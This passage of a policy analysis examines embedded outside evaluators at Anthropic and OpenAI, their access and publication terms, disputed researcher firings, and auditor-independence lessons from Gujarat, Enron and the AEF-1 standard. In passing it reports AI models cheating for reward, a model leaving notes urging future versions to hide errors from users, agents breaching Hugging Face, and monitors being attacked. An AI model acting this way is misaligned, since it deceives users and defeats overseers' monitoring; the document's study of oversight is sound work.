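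There is less evidence that the investigation changed what Anthropic did. On 12 September, while METR was still collecting evidence, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. Anthropic had begun the process with METR earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating. McCandlish promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the acceleration, including where the company stood against its scaling policy, and announce new safety and security measures. He did not say that Anthropic would restore any of the redacted evidence.

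## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

METR's autumn investigation of Anthropic depended heavily on data the company had collected for it. An evaluator who works in the developer's offices, with a company laptop, can look for evidence without asking for each item first. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to bring in such embedded evaluators as the first step of a plan to slow AI development. According to Tom's Guide, Anthropic said they would have access comparable to an employee's, so that they could observe training, speak to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. The same day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that OpenAI would do the same.

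Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR staff were working inside the company. OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. The table compares the three arrangements with the fullest published terms. The terms for METR at Anthropic come from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Transluce published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo's terms come from UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* and from posts by Apollo and OpenAI that Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

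| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside | Six | Several; number not given | Six |
| Length of stay | Not reported | Six weeks from early December 2026 | Four months |
| What they may see | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, past transcripts and safety documents | Selected models, checkpoints, code, training data and monitoring records, for agreed claims and periods |
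| Whom they may speak to | Anthropic's employees | An OpenAI contact and, in disputes, executives and a board committee; other staff not specified | Employees whom OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest names |
| Who approves the evaluators | Not reported | OpenAI | Not reported |
| Who pays | METR takes no payment; Anthropic supplies hardware and offices | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | Not reported |
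| What the company may redact | Material in narrow, preset categories | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| What they may publish | Assessments of risks, incidents and practices, and objections to redactions | Results on released models only | Two reports, with limits on what employees tell them |

### What METR may see and publish at Anthropic

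Anthropic's employees can tell the METR team what they would tell a colleague who works on alignment risk, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. The lack of access to customer data and lawyers' advice probably hinders the evaluators little. The ban on information about architecture, the design of a model's network, could hinder them more. For example, a model that reasoned more in internal numbers and less in readable words would be harder to monitor, and an evaluator who can't see the design may be slow to learn of such a change.

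According to Clubic, Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work for its competitors. Anthropic says it generally tries to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. The fear has some basis. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models earlier in the year and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. METR keeps the six-person team apart from the rest of its staff, so even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the team is doing.

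Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications, and METR "is free to characterize our redactions publicly", in Anthropic's words, translated from Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). METR can also say whether it thinks the redactions were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. These terms clearly improve on the general veto Anthropic held over METR's review of the February Risk Report.

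How much the new rule improves on the old one depends on which categories of information it allows to be redacted. Anthropic regards details of its computing power and training as commercially sensitive, but METR needs those details to explain how fast the models are improving and why. METR's November report on the acceleration doesn't show how the new rule works, because it was covered by a broader right to redact anything non-public. METR's right to object will help readers notice a disputed redaction, but they will still have to decide whom to believe without seeing the evidence.

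METR seems to have got these terms by bargaining. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open. The day before the announcement, METR publicly proposed that developers allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access. METR could press for such terms because it is well known and has its own donors, but a smaller group might have had to accept less.

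Some critics doubt that METR is independent. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, points out that METR came from the AI safety movement, which has close ties to Anthropic. METR is funded by donors, so it doesn't need Anthropic's money, but that doesn't address the criticism that the two share assumptions. METR's public finding that Anthropic had understated its own acceleration is some evidence against Sacks's view.

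### The terms for newer evaluators

Anthropic has three tiers for outside evaluators, and METR is the only one on the highest. On the lowest tier, an evaluator carries out a narrow investigation with whatever access Anthropic grants and needs the company's approval to publish. On the middle tier, an evaluator sees more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that it can challenge publicly. The highest tier adds employee-like access.

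SecureBio, on the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report and has already published a pilot review of the previous one. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards. Accenture, which Anthropic pays and already does business with, is to run simulated attacks on the models and test their safeguards through its AI subsidiary, Faculty. Anthropic has also begun talks with Hugging Face and others.

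Anthropic reasonably gives newer partners less access at first, while it checks whether they can keep secrets and have the skills and resources for the work. But the company alone decides who gets more access, and it decides after seeing what the evaluator wants to publish. An evaluator that hopes for better access therefore has a reason to soften its early reports, which it also needs Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio again faces a conflict between its rule against hiding bad results and a contract that requires a developer's approval. Anthropic could reduce the problem by publishing its criteria for expanding access in advance.

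### Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI

Transluce will examine OpenAI's internal alignment tests as well as its models. OpenAI runs these tests late in training to find out whether a model deceives people, manipulates them or cheats to earn a reward. Transluce wants to know how much of that behaviour the tests catch, which matters because OpenAI relies on them whenever no outsider is present.

To do this, Transluce will get a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and their raw reasoning. It will also get a selection of the tests, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and documents from OpenAI's safety cases (written arguments that a given activity is acceptably safe). It can run some of its own tests as well.

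A second set of tests would help estimate how many kinds of bad behaviour the first set misses. Suppose, hypothetically, that OpenAI's tests catch 60 kinds and Transluce's catch 40, of which 30 were already on OpenAI's list. OpenAI's tests caught 30 of Transluce's 40, or 75%, so if that rate holds generally, there are about 80 kinds (60 / 0.75). OpenAI would have missed about 20, including about 10 that Transluce also missed. This estimate assumes that the two sets of tests are independent. If both tend to catch the same behaviours, the true number missed is higher.

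OpenAI must approve each member of the Transluce team and can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are ordinary grounds, but a company could use them to keep out an awkward critic. Transluce can ask for more access during the stay, and OpenAI decides whether to give it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This condition is useful because a developer that refuses a reasonable request will at least do so publicly.

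The most serious restriction applies to models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce can study at least one but cannot publish any results about it. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of such a model, so if Transluce found the same tendencies in another, it could not tell the public. The pilot is stricter in this respect than the agreement under which Wijk and colleagues investigated the breach, which let them publish a good deal about the model involved, even after redactions. Transluce doesn't say whether it could publish such results after OpenAI released the model.

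Transluce will give its unredacted findings, including material the public won't see, to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also take a dispute over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee, or raise concerns with the committee directly. This reduces the chance that executives hide a bad result. A report to the committee might also combine warnings that different teams hold separately, as OpenAI's teams did before the Hugging Face breach. But outsiders won't know whether the committee acts on findings that aren't made public.

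### Apollo's four claims

Apollo will investigate whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers, which it calls subversion, and whether the company would notice. It has four claims to test:

1. Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert.
2. Strong tests and simulated attacks do not bring out subversion.
3. The models have not attempted subversion during use inside OpenAI.
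4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

An ordinary pre-release test mainly addresses the second claim. Apollo needs inside access to assess the others, because it has to see what OpenAI rewarded during training and what the models did for OpenAI's own staff. The third claim also depends on the fourth. If a model can plan against its developer without leaving readable traces, Apollo could search every record, find no attempt and still not know whether there had been one. According to UA.News, OpenAI has reported that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes during training that advised future versions of itself to hide errors from users. That shows some of this behaviour is detectable, but not how much OpenAI misses.

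Apollo plans two reports, one on training incentives and one on the other three claims, and each will list the questions Apollo couldn't assess. OpenAI may withhold material if sharing it is technically infeasible or would endanger security or expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it looks bad. This rules out the worst motive, but a company can nearly always find an intellectual property reason to withhold details of how it trained a model.

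Apollo also cannot publish information based on discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions.

This rule is defensible because an employee may misremember an event or misdescribe another team's work, and attestation makes the company stand behind the corrected version. But suppose an engineer tells Apollo that staff saw agents reaching the internet weeks before an attack, as happened at OpenAI in May. Apollo could publish this only if it found the records or if OpenAI confirmed an embarrassing fact about itself. Asking for confirmation could also expose the engineer, since Apollo may speak only to employees OpenAI has selected, few of whom are likely to know about any one event.

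### METR and Goodfire at OpenAI

METR's main task at OpenAI is to look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and developers reward it for success, but they may also reward cheating without noticing. METR will be able to query checkpoints from the run, read transcripts and see what OpenAI's monitoring recorded. OpenAI chose the run, but METR can set its own priorities within it, such as looking for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. Training is a sensible place to look because early signs of the Hugging Face breach appeared there.

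OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed to another test of the systems that monitor AI agents inside the company. Earlier work suggests this could be productive. One METR employee and one Redwood employee spent three weeks in 2026 attacking OpenAI's monitoring and, according to METR, found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in March, with similar results. A developer can easily check such a finding by repeating the attack. Judging whether a model has bad intentions is much harder, so these successes are only modest evidence of how the longer stays will go.

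Goodfire's researchers, by contrast, will use their company's software to analyse models during training, mainly so that OpenAI's staff can fix problems, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but work done mainly for a developer's researchers is closer to engineering help than to a check on the developer.

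### Both companies against the open letter

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) provides a benchmark for judging these arrangements. It appeared as an open letter on 18 September, six days after the two pledges and before the companies announced the arrangements. Its more than 100 signatories include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, and staff of METR and Transluce. The letter isn't a neutral standard, because evaluators want better access and more freedom, but its signatories settled their conditions before they could know what either company would offer.

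Anthropic comes much closer than OpenAI to giving evaluators the access that the letter's signatories want. They want embedded evaluators to have the same access as a developer's highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data that belongs to customers and other third parties. METR roughly has this at Anthropic, though Anthropic also excludes architecture and legal advice, which goes beyond the letter's exceptions. Anthropic's offer also falls somewhat short of its own promise to let evaluators examine how it builds models. OpenAI selects the models, and in Apollo's case the employees as well.

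The letter's publication rule allows a time-limited redaction process to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. Anthropic's preset categories may satisfy this rule, depending on what they contain. OpenAI's right to request the removal of any non-public information from Transluce's report is too broad, and the ban on publishing results about internal models plainly violates the rule.

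The signatories also want evaluators to have prompt, unfiltered communication with a company's board. Transluce has the right to approach the safety committee directly, which largely meets this condition. The terms reported for METR at Anthropic include nothing comparable.

OpenAI also does better on the number of evaluators. The signatories want each developer to embed several organisations covering different areas of risk, and to let them disagree publicly. OpenAI has chosen four, while Anthropic has one on its top tier. Apollo and METR may reach different conclusions about similar behaviour. But all four of OpenAI's evaluators focus on alignment and safeguards, and none of their pilots covers biological weapons. Anthropic has SecureBio for that, on its lowest tier.

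METR and Transluce both meet the letter's conditions on ownership and payment. Accenture doesn't, because the signatories rule out evaluators that have other significant commercial business with the developer. Of the letter's conditions, both companies have apparently done least on protection from retaliation. This would include reasonable protection against lawsuits, and funding that continues even if the evaluator's findings offend the company. METR's donors provide some of that security. Transluce lists no protection against lawsuits among its terms, and OpenAI could decline to go ahead with the deeper assessment the two have planned for early 2027.

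Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, signed the letter in a personal capacity, and two months later his organisation accepted terms that fall short of it. Transluce had little choice if it wanted to work inside OpenAI, since nothing obliges the company to offer more. Transluce did publish the shortcomings, which many readers would otherwise have missed.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

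Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's four pilots and thought the partners credible, but wrote that the pilots did not meet Altman's commitment to embedded evaluators with employee-level access. Transluce also states that its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access".

OpenAI's announcement said the pilots supported its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The accord asks only for work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted by NPR, and OpenAI has plausibly made a start on that. Mowshowitz noticed that the announcement didn't mention Altman's earlier pledge. He reads the omission as a sign that the company is retreating from that pledge, though he hopes he is wrong.

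One possible defence is that nobody has agreed what embedded evaluation should involve. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) described standards for outside evaluation as "emerging". It was published in May, months before the pledge, so it wasn't a response to Mowshowitz, but the point is correct. Anthropic also acknowledges that standards for access, reporting and funding remain unsettled. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found no common framework for describing how much access an evaluator has, and noted that the EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means.

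Without a standard, a good deal of variation between companies is excusable, but this gap is less so because Altman had promised to match a particular offer, and Anthropic put most of that offer into practice in less than five weeks. OpenAI's better defence is that the pilots are a first phase. It expects further embedded work, and Transluce expects broader and deeper access in its next assessment. Starting small is sensible for a company that had trouble securing its own systems that summer. This defence will be much weaker if the 2027 agreements still let OpenAI choose the models and block results about internal ones.

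### The three dismissals

Embedded evaluators also need employees willing to talk to them. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety and alignment researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. At least two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), and Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR.

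OpenAI says all three fired researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a 9 October statement, it said its internal investigation had found a serious breach of trust beyond anything the researchers had described (reproduced in Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). It also said it had never fired anyone for raising concerns. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the Wall Street Journal reported that the allegation involved sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation, but OpenAI said the misconduct went further.

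The researchers gave a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed he was really fired because he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. He denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property and invited OpenAI to send the three researchers its specific concerns. Wang warned OpenAI's remaining staff that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outsiders.

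OpenAI hasn't said publicly what information the three researchers mishandled or what the further breach was, so outsiders can't judge whether dismissal was proportionate. The researchers haven't shown that they were dismissed for their safety work. There is some evidence against this, since Korbak had earlier written publicly that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and was glad the company let him say so. It is also possible that they broke a rule and that OpenAI enforced it more harshly because they were critics. To test that, somebody would have to see the messages, the policy and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches by other employees.

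Balesni and Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR, but it didn't. METR published the results of its attacks on OpenAI's monitoring on 22 October and was one of the four organisations in the November agreements. The dismissals may still have made employees less frank with evaluators. The three wrote to OpenAI's safety leadership that the firings were already making former colleagues afraid to speak, and OpenAI replied that it agreed with the letter's recommendations on openness and outside researchers. But OpenAI hasn't publicly explained what the three did wrong, which an engineer needs to know when deciding how frankly to answer an evaluator. Without that explanation, a cautious engineer will probably say less, even if all three dismissals were justified.

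### Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors

Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, though it concedes that the parallel isn't perfect. A large bank knows more about its own risks than any outsider does, so regulators station examiners inside it to spot dangerous behaviour before it harms the public.

METR's working arrangement at Anthropic, with a desk and roughly an employee's access, is similar to that of resident inspectors at US nuclear plants. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps these inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant, and its rules require the plant's owner to give them office space and the same access as regular employees.

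METR is inside Anthropic because Anthropic invited it, whereas a bank cannot refuse an examination. Examiners of national banks in the United States can look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and their agency can order the bank to stop an unsafe practice, fine it or remove its executives. The nuclear commission can suspend a plant's licence. METR cannot demand a document that Anthropic has excluded or order anyone to stop a training run. OpenAI could have restarted its hacking tests in July over an embedded evaluator's objection.

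METR has one advantage over bank examiners because it can publish its assessment of Anthropic, which the public can use to demand a response from the company or legislators. Examiners' findings about individual banks are normally confidential, so depositors seldom learn of a problem until the regulator takes formal action or the bank fails.

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs would rather have METR's arrangement with Anthropic than not, but he argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier developer. Large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of experience with the process. He expects METR's team to spend most of its time just keeping up with internal documents and to leave some important material unread. The three investigators of the Hugging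 Face breach had too much to read for even a single incident, and had to hand most of it to AI agents. Krell would judge Anthropic by whether it adds evaluators as its models become more capable.

Legal powers also only help if officials use them. Federal Reserve supervisors had found serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in 2023, but they didn't force the bank to fix them in time. An AI regulator with resident inspectors could make the same mistake.

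Even so, the nuclear system's protection for workers who report safety concerns would have helped in the dispute at OpenAI. Federal law forbids a plant's owner from punishing workers for taking such concerns to the commission. A worker who believes this has happened can complain to the Department of Labor, which can examine the employer's reasons and order the employer to reinstate the worker. METR is a private nonprofit, so an employee who talks to it can't count on the same protection.

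## Who chooses and pays the auditor

Anthropic chose METR and Accenture to examine it, and OpenAI chose its four evaluators. The best evidence on how letting companies choose their auditors affects the findings comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Four economists and the state regulator ran an experiment there in which about half the factories could not choose their auditors.

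### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 Gujarat has required factories likely to pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit. Under the original system, each factory hired and paid a private audit firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, took pollution readings and sent a report to the factory and the regulator. The rules looked strict because audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

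*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these safeguards had largely failed. A factory could shop for a lenient auditor, and a reputation for leniency brought an audit firm more work. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, well below what the researchers estimated a proper one cost. Some auditors probably reported readings they had not taken.

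The experiment ran for two years and covered 473 factories. For 233 of them, the researchers changed four things:

1. They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning the factory, usually within a couple of weeks.
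4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings came close to the colleges'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported readings below the legal limit, often only just below it. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to file such a report. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, a modest drop that came mostly from the worst polluters. Those factories faced the greatest risk from an accurate report, because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

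Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm reported more truthfully at the factories in the new system. The improvement therefore came from the terms of the work rather than from better auditors. This weakens any defence of today's AI evaluators based on their personal integrity.

The researchers made the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. They argue that each change depended on the others. A factory could still bribe an auditor who was paid a fixed fee if nobody checked the readings, and checks would do little if lenient auditors still got more work.

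### Which parts AI could copy

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy, since it only requires someone to hold the money and set a fair fee. But the researchers raised the money for the Gujarat study, so the experiment doesn't show who would pay for a permanent system.

Random assignment is harder because frontier AI has only a handful of evaluators, and they specialise. Gujarat had 42 audit firms at work in the first year of the experiment, all certified for the same job. SecureBio could not take over METR's study of research speed at Anthropic, and METR would struggle to run SecureBio's virology tests. Even with only two qualified groups, choosing between them at random would stop a developer from rewarding the more lenient one with work, but random assignment is impossible in areas with only one qualified group.

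Repeat checks would have to cover a larger share of AI evaluations than the 20% of readings repeated in Gujarat. If an audit firm there falsified ten readings, the colleges had about an 89% chance of repeating at least one of them (1 − 0.8^10, if the draws were independent). If an evaluator slanted two model tests in a year, the chance of at least one being repeated at the same rate would be only 36%. But there are so few evaluations of frontier models that a second team could repeat most of them. A saved checkpoint also stays the same between tests, unlike a factory's emissions.

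Gujarat's factories knew when their auditors were coming and could clean up for the day. The unannounced repeat visits made this harder to hide. A second AI evaluator could test the released product as an ordinary customer, without telling the developer.

Paying evaluators for accuracy would probably be a mistake at present. It worked in Gujarat because two competent people measuring the same chimney should get similar numbers. But two honest evaluators of GPT-5.6 Sol could have reported very different time horizons just by treating its cheating differently. A bonus for agreeing would encourage each of them to guess the other's answer.

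Gujarat's auditors also compared their readings with legal limits, whereas AI developers mostly set their own danger thresholds. A developer that could no longer choose its evaluator could therefore still decide what counts as passing. The factories presumably cut their pollution because they expected the regulator to see accurate reports and act on them. Without a regulator to act on the reports, the same reform might make AI evaluators more truthful but leave developers' behaviour unchanged.

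Legislators may not have learned from Gujarat. From 2028 Illinois will require large developers to commission their own audits, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Before the experiment, Gujarat also required companies to be audited and let them choose the auditor.

### Arthur Andersen and the reforms after Enron

An auditor can also depend on a client for other business. In 2000 Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million for its audit and about $27 million for consulting and other services. Challenging Enron's accounts would have put both sums at risk.

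Congress responded to Enron and similar scandals with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act barred accounting firms from selling many kinds of consulting to companies they audit. It moved the hiring and oversight of the auditor from executives to a committee of independent directors. It also created an oversight board that decides who may audit listed companies, investigates auditors and fines them. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission also wanted companies to change auditors at regular intervals, but Congress didn't require it.

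American companies still choose and pay their auditors. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform anywhere, including the American reforms, that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

Research on the act's effects is harder to interpret than the Gujarat results because the act changed many rules at once for every listed company, leaving no comparable group under the old rules. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found in 2011 that more than 600 small audit firms stopped auditing listed companies after the act, and that these firms had been weaker than those that stayed. This suggests that the new oversight drove out some bad auditors, but it is weak evidence about the effects of the ban on consulting.

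Koivula and Tlaie write that research on financial auditing shows that such dependence systematically biases findings in management's favour. Studies of consulting fees have reached conflicting results, so the claim is too strong for those fees. The evidence on the effect of who pays is clearer. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one that charged the companies it rated and one that charged investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the agency that charged companies had more business at stake.

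### Accenture's two relationships with Anthropic

Accenture began as Andersen's consulting business and had separated from it by the time Enron collapsed. It now has its own conflict of interest at Anthropic, because it evaluates the company's models and also earns money helping customers use them. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture and said about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. Nine months later, Anthropic announced that Accenture would evaluate its models. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion in building evaluation capacity over five years.

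Enron paid consulting fees directly to its auditor, while Accenture's income from Claude would presumably come mostly from Accenture's own customers. The conflict is similar, because if Accenture's evaluators found that Claude was unsafe for businesses, their colleagues would find it harder to sell Claude projects. American rules on financial auditing generally forbid an accounting firm from having this kind of close business relationship with a company it audits. Under comparable rules for AI, Accenture would have to give up either the evaluation work or the partnership.

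Accenture has many other clients, so it depends less on Anthropic than a small evaluator with only one contract would. The agreement also lets Accenture work for other developers and lets Anthropic bring in other evaluators, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. But the people at Faculty who do the evaluations may depend on this contract much more than their parent company does.

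The main risk in Accenture's tests of Anthropic's safeguards is that the testers don't try very hard and so find little, much as Gujarat's auditors seem to have skipped readings. Unless a second team also attacked the safeguards, neither Anthropic nor the public could tell whether the safeguards were strong or the testers hadn't tried hard enough.

Anthropic defends paying Accenture directly by saying that the work is important and urgent. In the long term, it says, the money "should come from pooled or government sources", The Straits Times reports. Importance and urgency are fair reasons for a temporary arrangement, but a five-year investment plan gives neither company much reason to replace it soon.

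### METR's donors and its need for access

METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, according to The Straits Times. It did accept free use of OpenAI's models for the Hugging Face investigation. That was worth less than 1% of what donors had committed to METR over six months, so METR could probably have paid for it. But only OpenAI could provide the transcripts and the interviews with its researchers.

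Refusing payment therefore protects METR from only one kind of pressure. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026) that independence is "not just a matter of not getting paid", because an auditor may also fear the consequences of an unfavourable report. METR would lose the ability to do its work, which may matter at least as much to an organisation that exists to inform the public about AI risk as losing revenue would to a commercial evaluator. The investigators admitted that concern about future invitations affected their drafting, which is the best evidence that this pressure is real.

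Donors may also influence evaluators. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines the 12 organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum, including METR and Transluce. It describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, which fund evaluators, and staff move between all three. For example, the chief executive of Guidelight, another evaluation group, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics and later ran the AI programme at a philanthropic organisation. A METR board member was previously a founding adviser to Transluce.

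Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if a charity with similar ties to BP and Shell funded those companies' inspectors. He applies a test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust an assessment materially less. He expects defenders to reply that donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles or that former employees have sold theirs. He answers that the structure matters more than any individual's intentions, and that evaluators also need to look independent.

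His case is reasonable by that test, since many people would trust a report less if they knew the evaluator's donors owned shares in the company. But he gives no example of a donor changing a finding. Donors are also less involved in the work than clients are. To influence a report, a donor would have to care about its effect on one investment and let the evaluator know that.

METR's public criticism of Anthropic in November, shortly before the company's planned share sale, may not be strong evidence against donor influence, because investors might well welcome news that a company is improving its products faster than it had admitted. A better test would be whether METR would publish a finding that threatened to delay a profitable model.

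### AEF-1 and its loopholes

People involved in the Forum answered Bak-Coleman's post by pointing him to AEF-1, their standard for independent evaluations. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) credits the December 2025 version to Conrad Stosz and colleagues. Stosz heads governance at Transluce and chairs the Forum, according to NPR, so evaluators largely wrote the standard for themselves. AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for an evaluation and includes a checklist for evaluators to complete. METR has published completed checklists with its reports.

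The reply didn't satisfy Bak-Coleman, whose *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* argued in December that the standard is full of loopholes. He points out that AEF-1 runs to about 19 pages, while the conflict-of-interest policy of the main committee of medical journal editors is about one. That comparison is a little unfair, because AEF-1 also covers matters such as how much time an evaluation needs, but his objections to particular clauses are stronger.

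One clause concerns whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". As Bak-Coleman points out, an evaluator who left the developer a month earlier, or who holds a job offer from it, could truthfully answer no. By comparison, the journal PNAS asks its authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

He gives three examples from published evaluations:

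- During METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic, one of the evaluators was in talks with the company about a job. METR still answered no to the question about simultaneous employment.
- A researcher who had consulted for OpenAI and contributed to the system card for GPT-4o later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated the same model.
- A former OpenAI employee worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, but the report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention his earlier job.

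AEF-1 partly answers the first example, because it also has a general rule that evaluators must clearly disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation. A job negotiation with the company under review is plainly such a conflict, and METR did disclose the talks, since Bak-Coleman's source for them is METR's own disclosure page. The third example suggests that the general rule can't be relied on to prompt every relevant disclosure, and a question about recent employment would be easy to add. Disclosure also leaves the conflicted person on the team. When a job offer is pending, it would be safer to take that person off the evaluation.

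Another clause bars the "system provider", meaning the developer under evaluation, from controlling the evaluator. Bak-Coleman objects that it doesn't bar control by a rival. His example is Goodfire, which now works inside OpenAI and took an investment from Anthropic in April 2025. He acknowledges that AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, and that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control. The clause does have this gap, but the example doesn't show that anyone has exploited it. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology have a stricter rule for the panels that write their guidelines. A member with ties to a competing manufacturer may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations.

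Bak-Coleman also thinks the standard is too lenient about family, friends and colleagues. He imagines an evaluator whose sister runs the company under review and whose father has invested in it, and says no specific question on the checklist would reveal this. The general duty to disclose should cover such an extreme case, but the person with the conflict decides whether to disclose it.

His objections about donors and future access are harder to answer by amending a form. He says AEF-1 allows an evaluator's donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Evaluators could ask their large donors about such holdings and publish the answers, though some donors might refuse. Every evaluator that depends on developers for access also wants to be invited back. Evaluators can't remove that wish, and disclosing it would tell readers nothing they couldn't have assumed.

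AEF-1 may still be useful as the minimum standard its title describes, but an outsider can't fully check whether an evaluator has met it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) applied the standard to a set of evaluation projects and had to judge access and independence from outward signs because the contracts were private.

### What each remedy would fix

Most proposals for making evaluators more independent change who pays them, who selects them or where they can work next.

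| Remedy | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pooled fund | A developer no longer pays its own evaluator | Developers can stop contributing |
| Compulsory levy | Developers can't withhold the money | Legislators have to pass it, and somebody still has to choose evaluators |
| Government payment | Evaluators need no money from developers or donors | Officials can apply pressure or cut the budget |
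| Random assignment | Leniency no longer wins work | Each area needs at least two qualified groups |
| Repeat checks | Skipped or slanted tests become easier to catch | The second team needs the same access |
| Waiting periods between jobs | An evaluator can't quickly trade a soft report for a job | Friendships and unsold shares remain |

Koivula and Tlaie offer the most detailed plan for a pooled fund. Each leading company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which Koivula and Tlaie estimate would be about $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would select and pay the evaluators. Evaluators would also have to rotate between companies after a set period. The Gujarat system already had a three-year limit and still produced false reports, so rotation does little if the company can choose the next auditor.

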